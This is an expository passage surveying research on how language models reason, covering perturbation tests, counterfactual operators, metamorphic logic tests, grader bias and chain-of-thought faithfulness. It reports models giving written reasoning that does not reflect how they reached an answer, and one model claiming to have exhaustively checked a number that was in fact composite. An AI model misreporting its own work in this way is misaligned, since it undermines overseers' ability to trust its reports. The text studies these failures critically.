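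Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) responded in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* by calling for more careful statistics in research on language models. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has an independent 80 percent chance of solving each problem. Its score on 100 problems then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points above the worst. Gaps of 12 and 15 points are therefore no larger than chance would produce. (Some problems are harder than others, which lowers the expected gap, so chance may not explain quite all of the variation.) Mirzadeh and colleagues are right that the scores of a pupil who understood the problems would not vary this much, but that is because the pupil would solve nearly all of them. The model's scores vary mostly because of its error rate, so the variation adds little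 evidence about how it reasons.

Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tries. But the models' results weren't independent, because they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to contain slightly easier numbers, almost every model would do better on them without having memorised anything. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers in similar ranges, so a large difference in difficulty is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

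Their results with irrelevant clauses are much stronger. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by over 65 percent in the worst case, which is far too much to be due to chance. Most models did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers and no extra clause.

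The five small kiwis still count as kiwis, so their size should not change the answer. The mistake is understandable, because nearly every number in a school problem matters and a reader has some reason to think that this one does too. Using every number is a shortcut that training would reward, since it works on almost all ordinary problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that change the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24, and a 25 percent discount on bills over $10 brings it down to $18. Accuracy fell as the problems grew longer. This is weak evidence of pattern matching, because a model that follows a sound procedure but sometimes makes mistakes also has more chances to make one in a longer problem. The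 team points out that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, but also notes that an added clause does not always add exactly one step.

All of these models are at least two years old, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that little follow-up on newer ones has been published. Golsefid found that o4-mini still solved over 96 percent of reworded school problems, which suggests that newer models would do better, although rewording a problem is a milder test than changing its numbers.

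### A new name for an old rule

A tester can also replace the rule needed to answer a question. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested models on counterfactual versions of familiar tasks and found substantial drops in accuracy. For example, in base nine, 46 + 35 is 82, but a model that recites ordinary base-ten addition will answer 81.

A drop on such a task has at least two possible causes. The familiar word "addition" may trigger the familiar method, or the new rule may be harder to apply. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) describes the Novel Operator Test, which separates the name of a rule from the rule itself. The test uses logical operators, which turn two truth values into one. For example, "A XOR B" is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Every problem defines its operator by listing the result for each combination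 of inputs, and the model must then find the value of a chain such as ((A XOR B) XOR C) XOR D.

The test includes an operator called ZENT, which is XOR under an invented name. On chains of five operations, each of the five models had ZENT and XOR scores within 4 points of each other, so the unfamiliar name made little difference. Four other operators with invented names follow less common rules. One of them, TARN, is true only when both inputs are false. Llama 3.1 70B evidently had trouble with these uncommon rules rather than with the invented names. On chains of eight operations, it scored 94.5 percent on the standard operators, 96 percent on ZENT and 66.5 percent on the uncommon operators.

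A familiar name can even reduce accuracy. On chains of two operations, GPT-4o scored 62 percent on XOR and 82 percent on ZENT. The researchers told it to answer only "True" or "False". It did so for XOR, but for ZENT it often worked through the steps first. When they asked it to show its work, its accuracy on two-step TARN problems rose from 33 to 100 percent.

GPT-4o's longer answers about ZENT nearly led to a false finding that the model depended heavily on the familiar name, XOR. In an early run, Rao and colleagues cut off every response after 256 word pieces. On five-step chains, GPT-4o scored 98 percent on XOR but only 44 percent on ZENT, because its ZENT answers were being cut off before the end. With a limit of 2,048 word pieces, it scored 100 percent on ZENT.

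On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong, even though its written steps were correct in all 31. Each time, the steps ended with the value "true", and the model then gave "false" as its answer. When the researchers showed it these steps in a new conversation and asked for the last value, it answered correctly every time. In a separate run, the researchers instructed it to look up the relevant row of the definition at each step, and it made no errors on 300 problems.

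When the researchers repeated the seven-step problems, the share of answers with this fault stayed at about 6 percent, but fewer than half of the original 31 problems went wrong again. The error rate was therefore a stable property of the process type, though the result of any one run was partly luck. The process that produces the answer includes the move from the last step to the answer. The failures occurred in that move, so someone who graded only the steps would wrongly call the process perfectly reliable.

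### Rewriting problems by the laws of logic

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied metamorphic testing to logic problems from three benchmarks that give each premise and conclusion both in English and as a formula. A model has to say whether, given the premises, the conclusion is true, false or unknown. Every test is an invariance test, because the researchers changed the formulas only in ways that logically cannot affect the correct answer. A language model then translated the changed formulas back into English.

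They defined 20 kinds of change, although one of them fitted none of the problems. From 76,298 possible pairs of original and changed problems they sampled 3,091 and gave them to six models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave conflicting verdicts on 20.8 percent of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 26.8 percent and DeepSeek Reasoner on 29.4 percent. The rates depended heavily on what had changed:

| What changed | Example | Conflicting verdicts, average (%) | Range across models (%) |
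|---|---|---|---|
| Set of premises | Put the premises in another order | 16.3 | 10.6–21.9 |
| Form of a statement | "If it is a social media app, it has chat" becomes "either it is not a social media app, or it has chat" | 24.8 | 21.4–27.9 |
| Names and predicates | "has chat features" becomes "has property Q" | 33.1 | 27.8–36.5 |
| Conclusion | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8 | 26.3–40.2 |

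Reordering the premises alone changed 14.8 percent of the verdicts. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the verdict changes when the same question is asked twice, so part of every rate in the table may come from random variation. The higher rates for renamed predicates and altered conclusions are harder to explain this way.

Out of every 100 pairs in the study, GPT-5.2 got both versions right on about 57, gave the same wrong verdict twice on 16, and changed its verdict on 27. When its verdict stayed the same, it was therefore right in 57 of 73 cases, or 78 percent. Its accuracy on the original problems was already 73 percent, so a verdict that stays the same after one change should be trusted only slightly more.

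Some of the inconsistency may come from uncertainty about the task, such as when to answer "unknown" instead of "false". Showing DeepSeek Reasoner a few worked examples cut its rate of conflicting verdicts from 29.4 to 20.5 percent, but doing the same for DeepSeek Chat raised its rate slightly.

Faulty test items could also inflate these rates, so Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the 4,613 conflicts they had found. GPT-5.4 checked whether the English wording of each changed problem matched its formula, and flagged 54 problems for human review. The reviewers found four mistranslations. A fifth conflict was false because software had misread a model's answer. In total, the audit found five false conflicts, or 1.4 percent of the sample.

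The true rate is probably higher, because the audit compared the changed English with the changed formula and so could not detect a benchmark formula that had never matched the original English. The paper's main example of a renaming failure seems to be such a case. In the original problem, a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and every type of algorithm except supervised learning is ruled out, so it follows that supervised learning was used. In the renamed version, the premise is only that *if* the model stands in a certain relation to something, then that thing has a certain property. The conclusion is that such a thing exists, but no premise establishes this. (For example, "any unicorn in the garden is white" does not imply that there is a unicorn in the garden.) The tested model changed its verdict from "true" to "unknown" and correctly explained that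 the premises did not guarantee that such a thing exists, but the study counts this as a failure.

This one example shows that the 1.4 percent excludes one type of false report, but not how common the problem is. A renaming test should therefore start by checking the original formula against the original sentence.

### Fallacies that people also commit

An inconsistent answer shows that something went wrong but not what. A theory of reasoning errors can supply more detail because it predicts particular wrong answers. One example is the erotetic ("to do with questions") theory of reasoning, which the philosopher Philipp Koralus has developed with several colleagues. According to this theory, people treat a premise that offers alternatives as a question and the next premise as information that helps answer it. They keep the alternative that best fits the new information and can drop the others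 too early.

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because the second alternative could be true even if Sally has a king. But Sally's king matches the first alternative, and about 60 percent of people say it follows that Mary has an ace.

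In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a program that implements the theory to generate 383 problems, each with a predicted fallacy. They set the problems in 12 invented settings, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, so that models could not rely on facts about the subject. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the premises.

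On average, the models gave a logically correct answer 41 percent of the time, with a range from 19 to 92 percent. The researchers chose the problems to provoke mistakes, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about reasoning in general. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate, but their errors were more often the predicted fallacy. This rank correlation was moderate (0.36). The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were from early 2025.

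They also reversed the order of the premises, which is an invariance test because the order doesn't change what follows from them. People commit fewer of these fallacies when the order is reversed, and so did most of the models. Reversal corrected 68 percent of GPT-4.5's fallacies and half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These percentages probably overstate the effect, because the researchers started from questions that a model had got wrong. The model would have answered some of them correctly if asked again in the original order, and the researchers don't report checking this.

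Keeping the best-fitting alternative also produces many correct answers. Given that either Mary has an ace or John has a queen, and that John doesn't have a queen, the procedure gives the valid conclusion that Mary has an ace. On a test full of such arguments, the procedure would look like sound deduction, much as adding looks like multiplying on 2 × 2 in Lyons's example. The procedure and sound deduction give different answers only on problems like the one about Sally's king. The theory is useful to a tester because it predicts which problems those are.

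### Changing one premise and checking the steps

The tests so far compare final answers. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) compares the written steps to find out which premises each step depends on. The audit uses ProntoQA, a benchmark of short proofs about invented categories. For example, bunpuses are belnuses and Rex is a bunpus, so Rex is a belnus. Because the benchmark supplies the correct proof, a tester knows which premises each step requires.

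To check whether a step depends on the premise "bunpuses are belnuses", an auditor replaces "belnus" with a new word, "zqbelnus", in all the premises and runs the model again. If the step's conclusion changes from "Rex is a belnus" to "Rex is a zqbelnus", the auditor records the step as dependent on the premise. If the conclusion stays the same, the auditor records the step as insensitive to the premise. As a control, the auditor rewords the premise without changing its meaning. If the step changes in this case, it is sensitive to the wording rather than the meaning.

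Nakamura applied this to 50 problems that GPT-4o had solved correctly. The audit reported 189 dependencies, of which 150 were real, for a precision of 0.794. The proofs contained 183 dependencies that it could have found, so its recall was 150/183, or 0.820. Of the 39 false alarms, 36 came from slight random variation in GPT-4o's output between runs, which occurred even with random sampling turned off. Running each test three times and taking the majority result should remove many of them.

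Of the 50 correct solutions, 33 contained at least one step that was insensitive to a premise it needed. Nakamura calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". However, all 33 cases involve premises that introduce an individual, such as "Rex is a bunpus", and Nakamura acknowledges that the audit has a blind spot for these.

The blind spot comes from replacing the word in every premise. To test the premise "Rex is a bunpus", the audit changes every "bunpus" to "zqbunpus", so the premises become "Zqbunpuses are belnuses" and "Rex is a zqbunpus". It still follows that Rex is a belnus, because the replaced word links the two premises and doesn't appear in the conclusion. A perfect reasoner would reach the same conclusion as before, and the audit would flag its solution. For this kind of premise, the audit runs an invariance test but scores it as a required-change test. The 33 flagged solutions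 are therefore no evidence that GPT-4o reasoned badly.

Two further results support this reading. An earlier version of the audit sometimes matched the model's steps to the wrong steps of the proof, and it flagged only 28 percent of the solutions. Correcting these mismatches raised the figure to 66 percent. When Nakamura audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which set out its proofs in a very regular format, every dependency the audit reported was real, yet it flagged 49 of 50 solutions.

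Replacing the word in only one place is a better test for these premises. If Rex is a zqbunpus but the rule is still about bunpuses, nothing follows about whether Rex is a belnus, so a model that relies on the premise should stop concluding that he is. Combining both kinds of replacement raised recall to 0.895, but precision fell to 0.756, even after Nakamura filtered out steps that had changed only because an earlier step had.

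Even a real dependency in this sense is limited evidence of reasoning, because a model that copied the last word of a rule into its next line would also write "zqbelnus" in the right place. The audit can show that a step follows the text of a premise, but not that the final answer depends on the step.

### What else a replacement changes

A replacement rarely changes only one thing. If 14 pens become 4,817, the subtraction gets harder. If they become 3, Ann can't give 5 away and the problem has no sensible answer. If the pens become zqpens, the model has to read an unfamiliar word, and if they become elephants, the story becomes implausible, which can affect accuracy, as content effects do. So a wrong answer might occur because the new version is harder, less familiar or less plausible, rather than because the model memorised a solution to the original.

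Testers can measure some of these effects separately. For arithmetic, they can give the model the bare sums as well as the word problems. Suppose that a model solves 95 percent of the original word problems and 85 percent of the versions with new numbers. On the bare sums, it gets 99 percent of the old ones right and 90 percent of the new ones. If a correct answer requires both setting up the right sum and calculating it, and mistakes in the two are independent, then:

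share of sums set up correctly = accuracy on word problems / accuracy on bare sums

Dividing the model's accuracy on the problems by its accuracy on the sums alone gives 0.95 / 0.99, or 96 percent, for the original problems and 0.85 / 0.90, or 94 percent, for the new ones. Almost all of the 10-point drop in accuracy on the problems therefore comes from harder arithmetic. If the model had scored 99 percent on the new sums too, the ratio for the new problems would have been 86 percent, and memorisation would be a much more plausible explanation for the drop.

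The same approach works for other confounds. ZENT keeps the rule the same, so it controls for the unfamiliarity of a name. Replacing trout with both salmon and dolphins controls for plausibility.

Wrong answers can also indicate how a model reached them. In the Novel Operator Test, Claude Sonnet 4 made 14 errors on two-step chains of an operator called DREM, which is true when its inputs match. Each time, it gave the answer that AND would have produced. This suggests it substituted a familiar rule, although when the only options are "true" and "false", a wrong answer can fit several explanations. Numerical answers make it easier to tell explanations apart. When Ann's 14 pens become 23 and the right answer becomes 18, a model that answers 17 has probably made a subtraction error, one that answers 28 has added, and one that answers 9 has probably reproduced the solution to the original problem.

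## Whether the written reasoning supports the answer

The steps a model writes before it answers may make a good argument without being the reason it gave the answer. Most readers will assume they are the reason, and reading them seems simpler than studying wrong answers, which are only indirect evidence of how a model works. An answer is based on a reason if the person or model gives it because of that reason, a relation philosophers call basing. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes a student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation and still answers correctly. The student's correct answer isn't knowledge, because it doesn't come from the explanation.

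Someone reading a model's steps can ask whether the argument is valid, whether it caused the answer, and whether the process behind the answer is reliable. Two of these can be true even if the third is false.

A model may give a valid argument for an answer that it reached another way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, which is sound. It had in fact used a different method, which may well be reliable for short sums.

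An invalid argument can also produce answers that are nearly always right. Suppose someone reasons that rain makes the grass wet, the grass is wet, and so it rained. The argument is invalid because something else could have wet the grass. But if rain is nearly always the cause where they live, they will rarely be wrong.

Now suppose this person moves to a town full of sprinklers and still treats every "if" as working in both directions. When told that it has rained, they conclude that the grass is wet. This argument is valid, and it is why they believe the conclusion. But the same habit makes them infer rain whenever a sprinkler has wet the grass, so the habit is unreliable.

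Chacón Sartori argues that language models' outputs are systematically not based on the reasons given for them. In one experiment, a model recommended a change to a program because it would reduce delays in fetching data from memory. The program ran faster, but for a different reason. Across these experiments, only 41 percent of the model's explanations were right, although its recommendations often worked. In a second set, 90 percent of the explanations were right, but only 60 percent of the recommendations worked.

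A model could produce these results and still base its answers on its written reasoning. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a false theory has based the prescription on that theory, even if the drug works. A doctor can also base a bad treatment on a correct diagnosis. To find out whether an answer depends on a reason, one has to change the reason and see whether the answer changes.

### Shortcuts that experts reject

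Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied correct answers that models reach by the wrong kind of method. They define a solution hack as a solution with a correct final answer that uses a shortcut, at an essential step, in place of the skill the problem is supposed to test. They set three conditions:

- The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is there to test. Guessing an incidental value doesn't count.
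- It bypasses the skill. An unusual but legitimate way of using the skill doesn't count.
- The reasoning doesn't establish the answer independently. It shows only that the answer fits some of the constraints.

The same technique can therefore be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a metal salt. It derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every constraint and used the equation to exclude other metals. In another, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 percent metal by mass. It remembered thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage matched and considered no other salt. Ren and colleagues count only the thallium solution as a hack.

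Experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and found such shortcuts in 35 percent. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automatic check had flagged, so this figure isn't an estimate of the normal rate.

A majority vote of three models judged the full set of 3,528 solutions, and no model voted on its own work. The vote matched the experts' labels on 75 percent of the solutions they had labelled, while calling every solution clean would have matched 65 percent. It caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts (61 percent) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions.

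Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the judge missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported. Whether that holds elsewhere depends on how common shortcuts are. If only 10 of every 100 solutions contained one, a judge with the same error rates would catch about 6 and wrongly flag about 15, so its estimate would be about twice the true rate. In practice the judge flagged very few easy solutions, so it must wrongly flag a smaller share of those. A separate correction based on the experts' labels also raised the estimates for the three models whose solutions the experts had labelled. The overall rates are therefore probably too low, but a low rate for a single model could be either too high or too low.

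The judge flagged shortcuts in 2.2 percent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, which the definition, read strictly, excludes. Among correct answers to the competition and exam problems, the share that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for the much weaker GPT-4.1. Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts, though Claude Opus 4.8 took more than Opus 4.7. The study doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

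The researchers then forbade shortcuts. Their strictest prompt told three models to name the derivation they would use, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. On 1,008 solutions to hard problems, this changed the percentages as follows:

| | Ordinary prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a shortcut | 22.3 | 6.9 |
| Correct answers | 41.5 | 33.3 |
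| Correct answers without a shortcut | 34.7 | 31.3 |
| Declined to answer | 0.0 | 22.5 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had never reflected real ability, but the figures only partly support this. Of the 8.2 points lost, 3.4 came from correct answers reached without a shortcut, so the prompt also suppressed good solutions. A milder prompt, which allowed systematic search where that was the intended method, reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points and left the share of properly derived answers about the same.

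### Six primes found by search

The paper's main example of a solution hack shows why a forbidden method can still be a good one. The problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave the right product.

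Ren and colleagues say that this search meets all three of their conditions for a hack, since the model verified only that its candidate matched the given product. But a match is conclusive for this problem, because every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. No other six primes can multiply to the given number. The search therefore establishes the answer, so it doesn't meet the condition that a hack must not do so.

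The solution may still bypass the skill that the problem's writer had in mind, though it isn't obvious what that skill is, since using the sixth root to narrow the search already takes some number theory. Someone measuring that skill has a reason to withhold credit, but someone who only wants to know the primes doesn't, because the method will keep giving correct answers to similar problems as long as the arithmetic is right.

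The thallium solution is weaker because another salt could contain a similar percentage of metal, so its check isn't conclusive. A model also has to actually carry out the check it reports. In one solution that the experts labelled, a model wrote that it had exhaustively tested 987,643 and found it prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. The expert found the error by doing the arithmetic, while the automatic judge accepted the claim.

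Ren and colleagues' appendix reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max were right more often when they took a shortcut than when they didn't. The size of the difference follows from the published rates. For Opus, 42.0 percent of all answers were correct and 33.1 percent were correct without a shortcut, so 8.9 percent were correct with one. Shortcuts appeared in 20.9 percent of its solutions, and 8.9 / 20.9 is about 43 percent. The same calculation gives these percentages for other models:

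| Model | Correct overall | Correct with a shortcut | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 25.5 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 14.4 |

Shortcuts have an advantage of less than one percentage point for Opus and Qwen, which is far too small to recommend them. Knowing that an answer came from a shortcut is a strong reason to think it less likely to be correct for Gemini and GPT-4.1, but not for Opus and Qwen. The comparison isn't quite fair to either method, because models may take shortcuts mainly on problems they can't otherwise solve, or on problems whose answers are easy to check. On problems this hard, every model was right less than half the time with either method, so neither derivation nor guessing and checking was reliable enough to trust.

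### Errors in correct solutions

A shortcut, such as the search for the six primes, could contain no false statements. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for false statements rather than shortcuts. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, which produced 237 solutions. Physicists labelled 174 of these, two models labelled all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label.

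Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those contained at least one false step. The error labels are uncertain because the physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79 percent of the time, and the author decided the label for 16 of the 24.

Most of the errors were harmless. Eight were in an exploratory passage or were corrected later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that did not affect the result. Only two of the 154 solutions (1.3 percent) had no valid argument for their correct answer.

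In one of the harmless slips, the errors cancelled out. The model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation, but the factor could only be 1 or −1, so the two copies multiplied to 1. In one of the two serious failures, the right answer depended more on luck. The task was to count the values in a certain spectrum that lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were identical, and it also used a wrong frequency. The two values are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. The same mistake would probably have given a wrong count if the cutoff had been 11.8.

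Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in about a fifth of the correct answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which seems to conflict with Yeadon and colleagues' figure of 1.3 percent. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because the model gave no argument for it, so a model that recalled the right formula instead of deriving it would pass their test but could fail Ren and colleagues' test. The subject area also matters, since Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in only 5.2 percent of the correct answers to physics problems from the three models they tested with the stricter prompts.

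*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024), an older paper, reports a far worse result, with GPT-4 judging the reasoning valid in only 19 percent of the solutions that had correct answers. The models were weaker and the standard was different, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

### Graders that check the answer

Experts need a long time to check every step, so researchers would like models to do it. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find the first false step in each solution, both with and without access to the correct answer. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions a model flags and the share of sound solutions it passes.

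Knowing the correct answer raised the graders' average score from 0.64 to 0.80. They passed 76 percent of the sound solutions instead of 66 percent, and the share of wrong-answer solutions they caught rose by 30 percentage points. But the share they caught of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step fell by about 8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A program that only compared the final answer with the correct one would score 0.89. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers and pass all 130 sound ones, but it would also pass the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer with a false step.

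The researchers then kept each solution the same and changed what they told the graders about the correct answer. When they presented a solution's own wrong answer as correct, seven graders flagged a share of faulty solutions that was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a grader had previously found the exact false step without help. Graders passed 55 percent of those solutions when given the wrong answer as correct, compared with 1 percent when given the true answer.

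Falsely telling the graders that a sound solution had the wrong answer also misled them. The share of sound solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83 percent of the new cases they blamed a step in the middle of the argument. Stronger graders were no less susceptible. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of faulty solutions when it was given no answer, but 19 percent when it was given a false answer that matched the solution's.

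A grader can reasonably give weight to an answer that someone certifies as correct, but the grader's good score may then come from the certification. Answer keys are also sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found incorrect or physically defective reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

Graders can favour correct answers even without an answer key, because they can often work out the answer themselves. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using mathematics solutions with valid answers but flawed reasoning. To create the flaws, they removed a necessary premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or substituted a circular argument. Nine models each solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems, but as graders they often gave the flawed solutions full marks. GPT-5 recognised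 only 52 percent as flawed, while the best grader, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83 percent.

A group of 195 people did nearly as well at grading such solutions (75 percent) as at solving the problems (81 percent). They worked on an easier set of problems than the models did, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Like the models, they were close to chance at grading solutions with a missing step.

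Some of the spoiled solutions are less flawed than their label implies. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it never states. That was too generous, but the solution does correctly state that 20 is the only number that adds up to 60 with its double. This confirms the answer, much as multiplying confirms the six primes. A grader who seems to ignore a missing step may also have filled it in, as readers of proofs often do.

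Sun and colleagues found better evidence of bias by changing the internal activity of four open models. They replaced the activity for a solution's valid final answer with the activity for an invalid one. This often reversed the model's verdict on the reasoning, which shows that the answer influenced its assessment of the steps.

### Whether the steps cause the answer

A valid argument might still have nothing to do with why the model gave its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that the steps don't necessarily cause the answer just because they come before it. The model may settle on an answer early and then write an argument for it, which is called post-hoc reasoning.

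The paper tests whether the written reasoning supports the answer by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the remaining steps probably made no difference. Other researchers put mistakes into the steps and see whether the answer changes. Many steps matter little, as in the experiments by Kambhampati's laboratory and by Yu and colleagues.

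If a model gives the same answer after its written steps are changed, the original steps may still have contributed to the original answer. Someone who reads a train's departure time on a printed timetable believes it because of the timetable, even if they would have learned it from the station's screen had the timetable been missing. Similarly, a model with two ways of reaching an answer may use the written steps when they are good and another method when they aren't.

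Reasoning can be faithful even when the model gives the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers with and without reasoning matched mostly on questions where the model already strongly favored an answer, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when this preference was weak.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that experiments which corrupt the steps can also overstate how much a model relies on the last steps. Solutions in GSM8K, the set of school word problems, usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia gave solutions to a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, and asked it for the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution reduced accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia deleted the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption reduced accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly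 been copying the stated answer.

Garcia also attached a wrong answer line to correct reasoning. Models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) then got almost every question wrong. Larger models were misled less often, and one with 32 billion parameters followed the wrong line only about 1 percent of the time. On invented problems whose solutions never stated the answer at the end, corrupting the early steps lowered the score by 77 points, so the model used the reasoning when it had no answer to copy.

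These experiments test how a model reads a finished solution, which may differ from how it uses steps it is still writing. In Garcia's tests of models writing their own solutions, fewer than 5 percent of answers were settled early. Garcia recommends three controls for any such study: checking how often the model can answer from the question alone, noting where the solution states its answer, and corrupting the steps at every position. If the model solves 95 percent of the problems without written steps, researchers can learn almost nothing about what the steps do from its success with corrupted ones.

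Another approach compares a model's answers to two related questions without altering its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that must have different answers, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" They asked 15 models each question ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash said no 99 percent of the time when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the example they print, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It still said no 63 percent of the time when the question was reversed. This time it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

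Someone who saw only the river question would see a correct answer with a sound argument. The model's response to the reversed question suggests that a leaning towards "no" also influenced the answer, and that the model would have found some argument for "no" in either case.

The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general bias on questions of that kind. By this standard, 13 percent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The cause is uncertain. Changing the order of the names may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may lead it to a different answer, in which case its written reasoning could still be faithful. The researchers could partly detect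 the bias inside a model before it began to write, which is evidence against this explanation.

The very low rates do not show that the best models' reasoning is nearly always faithful. If a model has learned where both places are, and its answers are fixed before it writes any reasoning, it will still answer both questions correctly and pass. Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

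### Testing the rule a model states

Reasoning is easier to compare with an answer when the model has to state a general rule. In each ConceptARC puzzle, a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle involves a simple concept such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for both the new grid and the rule, and graded the two separately.

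OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 percent of the 480 puzzles when the grids were written as numbers, slightly more than people did. But about 27 percent of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7 percent of people's correct grids. The gap is somewhat uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify 19 percent of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and because people saw pictures while o3 received numbers.

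In one puzzle, which uses numbers to represent colours, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's written rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. That rule fits the examples and gave the right grid, but it depends on the arbitrary numbering of the colours. Renumbering them could change the rule's answer without changing which colour is in the middle.

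The model might have generated such a rule after producing the grid, without having used it. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90 percent of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. This doesn't prove that the model used the rule, but a model that had just picked the middle colour would be unlikely to describe such a strange procedure.

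The pattern reversed when the puzzles were shown as pictures. o3 gave the intended rule for 40 percent of them but a correct grid for only 29 percent, so it often found the rule and failed to apply it. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, another study of ConceptARC, used one model to judge another's reasoning and found that the soundness of the reasoning didn't match the correctness of the answer in 38 percent of 480 attempts. That figure includes both correct answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers from sound reasoning, so it isn't the share of correct answers that came from flawed reasoning.

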